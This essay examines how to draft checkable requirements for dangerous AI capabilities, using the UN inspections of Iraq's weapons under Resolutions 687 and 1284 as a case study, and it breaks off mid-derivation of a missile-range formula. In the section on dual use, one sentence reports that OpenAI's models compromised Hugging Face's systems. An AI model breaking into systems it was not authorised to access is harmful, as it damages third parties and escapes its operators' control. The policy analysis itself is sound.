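# Writing precise, checkable requirements for general-purpose AI capabilities

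## What makes a requirement checkable, and why AI capabilities are hard to bound

A compliance requirement is a duty stated so that someone can decide whether a party has met it. Speed limits work this way, and so do the better articles of arms control treaties. Governments, AI companies and the drafters of proposed treaties now want similar requirements for artificial intelligence, usually to ban certain dangerous abilities or to allow them only behind safeguards. The abilities that worry them, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking autonomously, belong to general-purpose AI models, which also draft letters, debug accounting software and perform many other tasks, most of which the developer did not specify in advance.

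*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that timely enforcement depends on checking, under both domestic regulation and treaties, and that states might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) defines the tools for this as ones that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. But to detect violations, both parties must be able to recognize one, which depends first on how the rule is worded and only then on the tools.

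An inspector can check the duty "do not fly a missile further than 150 km" by tracking a launch on radar and comparing the distance with the limit. The government under inspection may dispute the radar reading, but hardly what would count as a breach. If the duty is "do not build dangerous AI", the inspector can watch a developer's model write code and answer chemistry questions and still be unable to say whether it is dangerous, because the duty doesn't specify who would be using the model or what it should be compared with. The developer can say in good faith that it isn't dangerous.

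The missile duty simplifies a limit that the UN Security Council set for Iraq in *Resolution 687* (1991). The AI duty is a caricature, but it is close to a real proposal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt "dangerous AI capabilities advancement" while preserving access to current, safe applications. That phrase states an aim, and an inspector needs further articles to apply it.

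### Eight parts of a requirement

A duty becomes checkable when its text, or some document behind it, settles eight matters.

1. The object covered. The text names the things and the parties to which the duty applies.
2. The quantity measured. This is the property that an inspector reads off, such as range in kilometres.
3. The line. A value of that quantity, or a description in words, separates what the rule leaves alone from what it forbids or burdens.
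4. The test procedure. Two honest inspectors should get the same reading, so someone has to fix the instruments, the conditions and the number of attempts.
5. The standard of proof. This sets how strong the evidence must be before a party counts as compliant or in breach. "More likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt" can give opposite verdicts on the same file.
6. The party bearing the burden of proof. If the evidence is inconclusive, this party loses.
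7. The judge. A court, a regulator, a council of states or even the developer itself decides, and the judge need not be the body that ran the test.
8. The consequence, with its route of revision. A verdict has to lead to something, such as a fine or the end of sanctions, and someone needs the power to change the rule when it stops fitting the world.

Resolution 687 settled most of these for Iraq's missiles. A single phrase gave the object, quantity and line. Iraq had to act first, by declaring within fifteen days the locations, amounts and types of what it held. A new Special Commission would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. The Security Council itself would judge compliance, and the ban on imports from Iraq would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed the required actions. The Council also promised to review the sanctions regularly, except those covering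 the banned weapons. The resolution did not specify how to measure range or what standard of proof to apply.

"Do not build dangerous AI" specifies none of the eight parts, so legislators who start from such an aim have to fill them in one by one. The European Union's AI Act shows how much work this takes, starting with the object. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in *General-purpose AI models* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Neither phrase specifies anything an inspector could count. A recital (one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles) therefore adds a number, as the European Commission notes in its questions and answers on the Act. Models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a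 model, should count as general if their developers trained them on large amounts of data in a certain way. The parameter count is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the rule is really about. For the threshold above which a model presents "systemic risk", a recital of the Act again uses a verbal description, "high-impact capabilities".

### Inputs, capabilities, conduct and outcomes

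Someone drafting a rule to prevent a disaster can choose a quantity to regulate at any of several stages leading to it. The rule can address inputs, such as the computing power used in training, or capabilities, meaning what a system can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it tends to do or what people use it for. It can also address conduct, meaning the procedures a developer follows, or outcomes, meaning harm.

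Inputs are the easiest to check. A developer can estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, before training begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, says that data centre operators may be able to confirm the figure. Other inputs are harder to check, and outsiders may be unable to observe the size of a training data set. An inspector can also learn little from a count of operations about what the model does or who will use it.

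Capabilities are closer to the harm, and outside evaluators can rerun a test to confirm a developer's result. But if a developer has to test the finished model to find out that a rule applies, it is too late to change how it chose the training data. Capabilities are also hard to measure. As a precedent for rules of this type, Bommasani and colleagues cite the US limit on lead in the accessible parts of children's products, 100 parts per million, which laboratories can test. Chemists agree on what lead is and how to detect it, but evaluators have no such agreement about the ability to enable a cyberattack.

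A developer's conduct leaves records. An inspector can ask for a test report or security log and see whether it exists, much as a labour inspector asks for the log of workplace injuries. Companies already produce this kind of material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A few legal regimes have begun to require such practices. But a developer can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, and whether it followed a procedure well is again a matter of judgement.

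Harm is often hard to dispute once it has happened, but a rule meant to prevent catastrophes has to apply before one occurs. Regulators of other industries therefore limit estimated risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

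The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most advanced models, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that aviation's risk limits rest on empirical data and well-understood ways of failing, and that AI has neither. Koessler and colleagues add that a numerical limit on risk rewards anyone who produces an artificially low estimate. They advise using risk limits to help set capability thresholds (stated levels of ability at which a duty applies) and relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. That seems sensible, but it makes these decisions depend mostly on how well capabilities can be measured.

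### Why general-purpose capabilities resist definition

An inspector can measure some capabilities, such as the range of a missile. The capabilities of general-purpose AI models are harder to bound because of several properties of the models. The first is that they are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for both permitted and prohibited purposes.

A system that writes functional code can also help to write malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That ability is equally useful for patching software and for breaking into it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more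 than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. A ban on AI skill with computer systems would also have denied Hugging Face that help.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note that the chemical weapon sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector therefore has to determine whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present. Some chemicals also have both civilian and military uses, such as chlorine, which purifies water and has served as a weapon. But a chemist can identify chlorine without knowing what its owner intends, while the danger of an AI capability depends on the user. According to CSIS, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A novice and a state laboratory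 face different constraints, so the same model can be dangerous when used by one and nearly irrelevant when used by the other.

General-purpose models also have abilities that nobody designed. A missile's blueprint shows its intended range, but a developer has no equivalent document for a model, because the model acquires its abilities from large amounts of data and new ones sometimes emerge unpredictably. A list of forbidden abilities covers only those its drafters thought of. An inspector also cannot infer one ability from another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current capabilities "jagged": leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image. There is therefore no single scale, like kilometres for a missile's range, on which one limit would rule out every dangerous ability.

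Then there is the question of what it means for a capability to be present at all. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, offers a formal definition. Take a model M, draw a question q from a collection Q, draw a prompt p (the instructions and wording around the question) from a collection P, and score the answer with a measure m. The capability is present if the average score

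E[m(M; q, p)]

stays significantly above a baseline τ and survives small changes of wording. Every symbol here is a decision for whoever writes the rule. Q fixes which tasks count, P fixes how the tester puts them, m fixes what earns a point, and τ is the line.

How much hangs on Q is visible in biology. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in an actual laboratory found no significant effect on completing the several stages of the work. A rule about helping novices to write protocols would have caught the models in the first case, and a rule about helping them to finish the laboratory work would not have caught those in the trial. (The trial used models from mid-2025, so it says little about the strongest systems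 of late 2026.)

The definition also implies that no single answer can show whether a model has a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats a capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items. One failure may come from an ambiguous question or from software that misread the answer.

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require explicit training. An outside tester can't tell from a failed test whether a capability is latent or absent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) concludes that tests can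 establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. When a model fails, it may have needed a better prompt, whereas an inspector who sees a missile fall into the sea after 100 km at least learns something about its fuel tank.

The burden of proof therefore matters far more than its place in a list of eight parts suggests. If the developer must show that a capability is absent, no amount of testing is quite enough, but if the regulator must show that it is present, the developer can avoid the requirement by testing poorly. In 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) had anticipated the difficulty. A vague capability threshold does little harm while models fail even easy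 tests, because those models fall below it on almost any reading. Once models pass, someone has to design a harder test, and a vague threshold gives little guidance on what that test should contain.

Finally, a model may change after an inspector tests it. Since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the main training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so the same underlying model can cross a capability threshold months after its test. If a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy and alter them, safeguards are easier to remove, and nobody can recall the copies. A requirement therefore has to state whose later changes count and who is held responsible for them. The rules also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the inspection protocols of the Chemical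 Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, remain largely valid, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

### The two errors of any line

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a value and subjects those who exceed it to more scrutiny. Most risks vary continuously, so any discrete boundary is somewhat arbitrary for cases near it. The larger problem is that the quantity is usually a proxy. Bommasani and colleagues describe useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure.

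When a threshold relies on a proxy that doesn't match the danger, it is both over-inclusive, catching harmless systems, and under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. A threshold based on a company's headcount has both problems. It could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model, and perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which Bommasani and colleagues counted in 2025 as possibly small by such conventional measures. It would also cover a large established company from another industry that was only trying out the technology. According to the Frontier Model Forum, compute thresholds have the same two problems, because they may exclude small models with harmful capabilities and leave evaluators with too many large, benign ones to assess.

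Raising a threshold spares more harmless systems but lets more dangerous ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors together, a drafter needs a quantity that tracks the danger more closely, but such quantities tend to become known late, provoke disputes about method or be hard for outsiders to check. How much of each error to accept depends on what happens when a system crosses the threshold. A reporting requirement that covers a harmless system creates some paperwork, but a ban that covers one may deprive people of a useful medicine, and a ban that misses a dangerous system may allow the harm it was meant to prevent.

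A well-chosen threshold can also fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. An earlier AI rule in New York allowed this and led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether a company was breaking the rule or not covered by it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore ask whether outside parties can measure a quantity before recommending a threshold based on it. They also want lawmakers to keep the power to change which quantity is used, as well as the threshold's value, because a new value does not help once the quantity is no longer a good proxy for the danger.

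## The Iraq mandates: from an open obligation to named disarmament tasks

The 150 km limit on Iraq's missiles was one clause of a ceasefire. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out early in 1991. On 3 April, UN Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms for a formal end to the war. Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of its longer-range missiles and all its chemical and biological weapons. The same clause covered all stocks of agents (the toxic chemicals and disease organisms that fill such weapons), all components, and all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities. A parallel clause dealt with nuclear weapons and any material usable in them. Iraq also had to promise not to acquire any of these things in future.

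The resolution also served as a mandate, the text that sets out what an inspection body must verify and what powers it has. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) took the chemical, biological and missile programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already inspected civilian nuclear sites around the world, took the nuclear programme and set up an Action Team for it. UNSCOM had almost no existing inspection practice to copy. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, notes in its *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) that the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, that diplomats were still negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, and that no international system existed for missiles.

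Iraq was to hand over its weapons within 45 days of the Council approving a plan. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the closing chapter of the Compendium, many Council members and inspectors assumed that the whole process would take no more than a year. But UNSCOM's inspectors stayed until December 1998, and inspectors returned under UNMOVIC for less than four months in 2002 and 2003.

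The embargo on Iraq's exports, chiefly oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed "all actions" under the weapons articles. Partial progress did not count, so a government that had destroyed nearly everything had the same legal claim to relief as one that had destroyed half. Any of the five permanent members could also keep the embargo in place by vetoing a decision that Iraq had finished.

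### How "all" came to mean every item

The demand that Iraq account for every shell grew in steps rather than being decided in 1991. Each step was fairly reasonable given the one before.

The Council required Iraq to eliminate "all" weapons and did not specify any amount that could remain. Inspectors were to start from Iraq's own declarations, which works if the declarations are roughly true. But Iraq's first declarations understated its chemical and missile programmes and denied that it had any biological or nuclear weapons programmes.

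In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared. According to Iraqi statements that UNMOVIC collected in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, gave the order in early July. His men destroyed filled bombs and warheads, bulk agents, missiles and launchers. Iraq later said it wanted to be rid of items that would otherwise "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". In March 1992 it admitted destroying more than 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 banned missiles without declaring them. It also claimed to have destroyed most of the records.

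This changed what the inspectors had to do. They could no longer count the weapons, so they had to calculate how many there should have been. The method is called a material balance, and in simplified form it looks like this:

unaccounted for = (imported + produced) − (used + destroyed with proof + still on hand)

If Iraq had been honest and had kept good records, the result would have been close to zero for every type of weapon. Instead, inspectors had to reconstruct each term from suppliers' invoices, interviews, excavated fragments and surviving papers. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, gives an example in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000). Iraq declared that it had held 13,500 artillery shells filled with mustard, a blistering agent, just before the war. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 12,747, and Iraq said that coalition bombing had destroyed the other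 753 at two storage sites. Inspectors found no trace of destroyed shells at the main site, but at one of the two they found four intact shells on the ground, containing mustard that was still 94 to 97% pure. By 2003 the number in dispute was 550.

*Unfinished Business in Iraq*, by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, summarizes UNMOVIC's position just before the 2003 invasion. It includes what remained unresolved for several weapons.

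| Item | Iraq's own figure | What inspectors established | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scud-B missiles | 819 imported | The use or destruction of 817 | 2 |
| R-400 aerial bombs | 1,550 made (1,200 in its first account) | No firm total for production or destruction | At least 300 to 350 |
| Mustard-filled 155 mm shells | All destroyed | No proof of destruction for some | 550 |
| Anthrax | 8,445 litres made | Capacity to have made 22,000 to 39,000 litres | About 10,000 litres, by estimate |

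These remainders rest on different kinds of evidence. Scuds are large, and the governments that buy and sell them keep records, so UNSCOM could trace 99.8% of them. The anthrax figure is an inference. UNSCOM estimated how much anthrax Iraq's fermenters could have produced. Separately, it estimated that Iraq could have grown 15,000 to 25,000 litres with the nutrient supplies that Iraq failed to account for. Both estimates were well above Iraq's declaration. UNMOVIC concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had survived, though no inspector had ever seen them.

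Even the figures that looked simple were uncertain. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs on Iran in the 1980s than it claimed. If the document was right, this one error in the count of bombs used was larger than most of the unaccounted-for quantities that inspectors were arguing about. Iraq replied that the document was incomplete.

The last step concerned the burden of proof. After Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq blamed him for the concealment and handed over boxes of weapons documents that had been stored on his chicken farm. It also made new disclosures, particularly about its biological weapons. Each such disclosure proved that the previous "full" declaration had been false and gave inspectors a reason to doubt the next one. UNSCOM moved from checking declarations to something closer to detective work, and by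 UNMOVIC's account, Iraq increasingly had to prove that it had nothing left.

### Why "unaccounted for" does not mean "exists"

A remainder in a material balance has at least three possible explanations. Iraq may have kept the items, it may have used, lost or destroyed them without a record, or they may never have existed because someone overestimated how much Iraq made. The calculation gives the same number in all three cases.

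UNMOVIC respected this distinction in its wording. It wrote that "it cannot be excluded" that Iraq had kept some Scuds, which is true of nearly anything that nobody has seen destroyed. But a politician could easily turn "cannot be excluded" into "probably has". UNMOVIC also thought any remaining sarin munitions were unlikely to be usable, because Iraq's sarin was of poor quality, but that the mustard shells could still be dangerous.

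After the invasion of March 2003, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of weapons specialists, to search the country. In its 2004 report, the group reported finding a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining biological agent in 1991 and 1992, though it lacked the evidence to document this fully. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild these programmes once sanctions ended. Based on these findings, the remainders were mostly gaps in the records rather than hidden arsenals.

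The inspectors had good reason to chase gaps in the material balance. In 1995 one such gap, large imports of growth media that Iraq could not explain, forced Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme. A material balance is useful for deciding where to look. But in Iraq it also became the test of whether the country had disarmed, which was a problem because a country that has burned its records can't correct the balance even when it is telling the truth.

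The IAEA worked under the same resolution but still settled most of the nuclear questions. Its work programme of March 2003, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament?* (2003), states that by December 1998 no nuclear disarmament issues were unresolved. The agency had accounted for the nuclear material that mattered and removed everything usable in a weapon. It still had questions, for instance about how far Iraq had got with weapon design and centrifuges, and it lacked the documents to answer them. But it judged that the evidence formed a "technically coherent picture" and left the remaining doubts to long-term monitoring.

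The IAEA accepted a coherent overall account with some gaps, while UNSCOM kept asking for the missing items. The resolution set no standard of proof, so it allowed either approach. The IAEA's task was easier, because making weapons-grade uranium or plutonium takes big plants and leaves material that inspectors can measure, while a biologist can regrow anthrax from a small sample. The IAEA's success did not ease the restrictions on Iraq's exports, because relief depended on all the weapons articles together.

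### Ritter's case for judging capability

In June 2000 Ritter argued that Iraq had been disarmed, which was surprising because he had led UNSCOM's investigation of Iraqi concealment. Iraq had by then kept inspectors out for 18 months. In December 1998 the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for 72 hours, citing an UNSCOM report on Iraqi non-compliance that the Council had not yet discussed, and Iraq then refused to deal with UNSCOM again.

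Ritter thought the Council had set the wrong test. He distinguished quantitative disarmament, meaning an account of every last weapon, component and bit of related material, from qualitative disarmament, meaning the elimination of any "meaningful, viable capability" to produce or use such weapons. Resolution 687 required quantitative disarmament, but Iraq had destroyed the evidence, so no amount of inspection could complete that account. He argued that Iraq had reached qualitative disarmament as early as 1997.

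Ritter argued that inspectors or bombs had destroyed the main chemical weapons plant and most of its equipment, along with the declared biological production facilities, and that agent from the mid-1980s would have decayed long ago. The missing mustard shells might exist, but he considered a few hundred no serious threat because an artillery attack with chemical weapons takes thousands of rounds. Iraq could in theory have scattered production equipment among civilian factories, and an internal UNSCOM paper from 1998 warned that every piece of such equipment had a civilian use. But the same paper noted that the pieces form a weapons plant only when assembled in a particular configuration, which Ritter argued regular visits would reveal. A production run also needs several hundred tons of precursor chemicals, which are hard to hide.

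He wanted the Council to replace both of its resolutions with one that set qualitative benchmarks, to lift sanctions once inspectors had verified that Iraq met them, and to keep monitoring the country indefinitely.

Some of the serious objections came from Ritter's former superiors. Rolf Ekéus and Richard Butler, who had chaired UNSCOM in turn, feared that Iraq could quickly restart chemical and biological production if it had kept what some inspectors suspected. Ritter answered that American intelligence would see a chemical plant and that biological weapons require a large, sophisticated infrastructure. But he conceded in the same article that national intelligence had missed Iraqi weapons programmes before, which weakens his first answer. UNSCOM's biological experts, backed by outside panels, had also found Iraq's account of its biological programme inadequate on every level. Ritter's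 argument also relied on monitoring, which had stopped, and he admitted that nobody could say for certain what had happened since.

The test is also difficult to apply because someone has to judge what counts as "meaningful" or "viable". A Council that disagreed about two missing Scuds would have disagreed at least as bitterly about the word "viable". UNMOVIC's assessments from early 2003 show how the argument might have gone. UNMOVIC thought that Iraq could not currently make mustard because it had no dedicated facility, which could be read as a pass. But it added that Iraq had the necessary equipment spread around the country, and that mustard was the agent it could most easily produce. It also found that Iraq had the technology and materials to start producing anthrax.

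Ritter turned out to be closer to the truth about Iraq's stockpiles than most of his critics. His standard also had a clear advantage over the quantitative one because Iraq could have met it. Iraq could have shown inspectors its existing factories and current activity, but it could not recreate records that no longer existed. However, his standard would have made compliance depend more on the judgment of the Council, which still had the final decision.

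### Resolution 1284 and its promise of precision

The Council had meanwhile tried another approach, setting up expert panels in January 1999, one of which reviewed disarmament. According to the Arms Control Association, that panel reported that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes but that important issues remained. It also warned that the risk of Iraq rebuilding the programmes would grow while inspectors stayed out.

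In December the Council adopted *Resolution 1284* (1999), which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission. Paragraph 7 addressed the open-ended obligation by requiring UNMOVIC and the IAEA each to draw up a work programme for the Council's approval within 60 days of starting work in Iraq. Each programme had to include the "key remaining disarmament tasks". The Council decided that what Iraq had to do for each task "shall be clearly defined and precise".

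Under the same paragraph, the obligations of Resolution 687 still "constitute the governing standard of Iraqi compliance", so the tasks were milestones toward fulfilling the old total duty and did not replace it. The Arms Control Association explained at the time that critics of UNSCOM saw little reason for Iraq to cooperate if it could not, in the words of China's representative, "see the light at the end of the tunnel".

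The resolution also created a smaller reward that Iraq could earn sooner. The Council intended to suspend the civilian trade sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days and made progress on the tasks. That first 120-day period would start once both inspectorates had reported that monitoring was fully running. If the head of either inspectorate reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise. Lifting the sanctions permanently still depended on Resolution 687.

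Resolution 1284 was meant to be precise, but it left a lot open. The Association pointed out in its introduction to *UN Resolution 1284* that the Council had defined neither "key remaining disarmament tasks" nor "cooperated in all respects". The Council had a practical reason for waiting, since inspectors who had been away for a year could hardly say what was left to do. But Iraq had to let the inspectors in before it could learn what they would ask. Iraq refused, and Ritter thought the new terms made refusal more likely, because suspending sanctions was worth less to Iraq than lifting them, as it had been promised in 1991.

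The Council was also no longer united. It adopted the resolution by 11 votes to none with four abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)*. China, France and Russia, three of the five permanent members, abstained.

### What UNMOVIC asked for in March 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after the Security Council had given the country a "final opportunity" in Resolution 1441 and while American forces were gathering in the region. UNMOVIC had been compiling and reviewing material on Iraq's weapons since its creation. Its database of about a million entries drew on UNSCOM's archive, Iraqi declarations, suppliers, intelligence reports and its own inspections. UNMOVIC used this material to write an internal paper on about 100 unresolved issues, which it then grouped into 29 "clusters"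 under four headings: missiles, munitions, chemical and biological. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, told reporters in early March 2003 that each cluster ended with what Iraq could do to settle the issue (UN News, 2003).

Every cluster in the UNMOVIC paper has four parts. Two give background, one assesses what is still in doubt and why, and one lists actions Iraq could take. UNMOVIC believed that the Council had demanded precision to protect Iraq from "moving of the goalposts", meaning new demands for evidence after Iraq had supplied what inspectors first requested. UNMOVIC also admitted that it was usually easy enough to describe an unresolved issue precisely but often hard to list every way Iraq might resolve it.

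In a separate part on the years without inspections, for example, UNMOVIC suggested that Iraq provide the names of everyone who had worked on the banned programmes and their employment records since 1998. It also asked for private interviews and full details of foreign suppliers. Iraq had not properly identified the suppliers of almost 500 missile-related imports. UNMOVIC wanted help setting up checkpoints to monitor road and rail traffic, because several governments had reported biological weapons factories mounted on trucks.

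Unlike "destroy all your weapons", most of these requests were specific enough for an official in Baghdad to act on the next morning, but he could not have known when he would be finished. UNMOVIC wrote only that the information might not bring "full certainty" but would help to raise confidence. The requirement's object and procedure had become much clearer, while its standard of proof was as open as in 1991. By contrast, the one large dispute that moved quickly that spring, over the Al Samoud 2 missile, was about whether the missile's range exceeded the 150 km limit.

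The draft work programme, dated 17 March and reproduced by the Acronym Institute, narrowed the 29 clusters to twelve key tasks. UNMOVIC chose them mainly by how dangerous each item would be if it existed, considering factors such as shelf life, lethality, quantity and readiness for use, and conceded that the choice was "inevitably a matter of judgment". Most of the tasks concern a particular weapon or agent, such as Scud missiles, the nerve agent VX, mustard or anthrax. The last two cover undeclared agents, including smallpox, and any banned activities after 1998, so they would have required Iraq to show that something had never happened.

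For each task, UNMOVIC listed possible actions, starting with handing over any remaining banned items. The actions were sometimes alternatives, and UNMOVIC did not exclude others. It set no deadlines for individual tasks. It thought Iraq could present and destroy missiles within days or weeks, but verifying that something was absent would take longer. With active Iraqi cooperation, it estimated that the whole programme would need "months rather than weeks or years". The IAEA's list was shorter and came with a time limit of two to three months for Iraq's part.

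Blix presented the programme to the Council on 19 March, the day after the UN withdrew its inspectors and the day the invasion began. The French and German foreign ministers praised the tasks as a credible way to disarm Iraq peacefully, but Blix said that a programme written for a large inspection staff inside Iraq now had "only limited practical relevance".

### How well the lesson on mandates holds up

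Four years later UNMOVIC concluded that an inspection agency's mandate should be "as specific as possible given the circumstances". It thought a specific mandate that the Council adjusts as events require was better than a vague one, whose loose language both sides "can and probably will" exploit. In one of its examples, inspectors could go anywhere at any time but also had to respect Iraq's sovereignty, and Iraq invoked its sovereignty to contest their access to "sensitive" and presidential sites. In another, the mandate concerned weapons of mass destruction, so Iraq objected when inspectors wanted to visit stores of conventional munitions. Through the 1990s the Council kept passing resolutions to close such gaps.

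UNMOVIC granted that "very specific clauses" may have limitations and drawbacks, but didn't say which. It also warned that many of its lessons might not carry over to other regimes, because the Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country and given inspectors powers that no state is likely to accept again. An AI treaty among willing governments would be negotiated under very different conditions.

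The Iraq case shows what a vague mandate can lead to, but it doesn't show that a precise one would have done better, because nobody ever tried to carry out the precise tasks. If Iraq had received them in 1999, it might have cooperated, or it might have completed all twelve and found one permanent member of the Security Council still unsatisfied. By then American law made removing Saddam Hussein a policy goal, which better drafting of the tasks would not have changed, and Ritter thought this goal ruled out any serious diplomatic initiative.

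UNMOVIC lists a specific mandate third among its key lessons. The first is unity among the permanent members of the Security Council, backed by military, economic and political pressure, and the second is cooperation by the inspected country. Its comparison of Iraq with South Africa and Libya supports that order. South Africa and Libya admitted to past weapons programmes and invited inspectors in. The inspections went ahead without incident, and the inspectors accepted both countries' declarations. UNMOVIC attributes the contrast with Iraq to openness and does not mention any difference in the wording of the mandates.

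Comparing the weapons fields within Iraq gives slightly more support for precision. UNSCOM and the IAEA dealt with the same government and the same Security Council in every field, yet the missile and nuclear cases came much closer to resolution than the biological one. By December 1992 Ekéus could already report a "practically complete picture" of Iraq's Scud-type missiles, provided that no new evidence contradicted it. But missiles and uranium are also easier to count than bacteria, and these cases alone don't show how much of the difference came from clearer rules and how much from easier counting.

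UNMOVIC's broader claim that the inspections largely succeeded also needs some discounting, partly because UNMOVIC was judging its own work and its predecessor's. If the Iraq Survey Group was right, Iraq secretly and unilaterally destroyed most of its hidden arsenal in 1991, when the inspectors had barely arrived. While UNSCOM was in the country, Iraq also passed off its main biological weapons plant as a civilian one until 1995 and began covert missile projects. But Iraq presumably destroyed the weapons because inspectors were coming, and Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis said that the inspections had deterred them from starting again. The inspections seem to have done a good deal to disarm Iraq without establishing that it was disarmed, which sanctions relief depended on.

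UNMOVIC drew its bluntest lesson from that failure: "Proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections." AI developers already face a version of this problem when testing can't rule out that a model would help someone build a biological weapon. More precise tasks reduce the problem, because a party can complete a task such as handing over a list of suppliers, but they don't remove it unless the text also states how much evidence is enough.

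Precise requirements can also miss what inspectors don't yet know about, as the history of Iraq's biological programme shows. If the Council had written a list of named tasks in 1991 based on what Iraq had declared, biological weapons would have been missing or listed only as a suspicion, and Iraq could have completed the list with its main biological weapons plant intact. The vague word "all" gave UNSCOM the authority to keep investigating until 1995. In 2003, UNMOVIC allowed for new tasks as inspectors discovered new issues. To Iraq, this would have looked very much like changing the requirements partway through, and the only protection UNMOVIC offered was that the Council would have to approve each addition.

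## Numbers, lists and purpose tests in earlier arms control

UNMOVIC and Iraq never settled how much anthrax had survived, but they resolved the case of the Al Samoud 2 missile in twelve weeks. Iraq declared the missile on 7 December 2002 and began destroying its stock under supervision on 1 March 2003. The inspectors could apply a numerical limit, a maximum range of 150 km. Negotiators have also limited dual-use technology by restricting what a party may test and by basing rules on an item's purpose, usually supplemented by lists. All of these approaches needed more supporting arrangements than the treaty wording suggests.

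### The Al Samoud 2 and the 150 km limit

Resolution 687 allowed Iraq to build missiles with a range of up to 150 km. The Al Samoud used the engine of the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile. Starting in June 2001, Iraqi engineers widened the body from 500 to 760 mm and called the new version the Al Samoud 2. According to UNMOVIC (2003), 13 of the missile's 23 flight tests went further than 150 km, and the longest reached 183 km.

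Although the violation looks clear, Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Security Council in January only that the missile might well be a prima facie case of a banned system. He wanted a technical review before reaching a conclusion, and asked Iraq to stop the flights in the meantime. Iraqi officials had assured him that the finished missile would stay under the limit. According to the Indiana Daily Student's *UN finds infraction* (2003), they argued that flights would be shorter once the missiles carried their full warheads and guidance systems.

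The physics supports Iraq up to a point. For a short flight, ignoring the air, a missile's greatest range is roughly

R = v² / g

where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Ignoring gravity during the burn, that speed depends on weight:

v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

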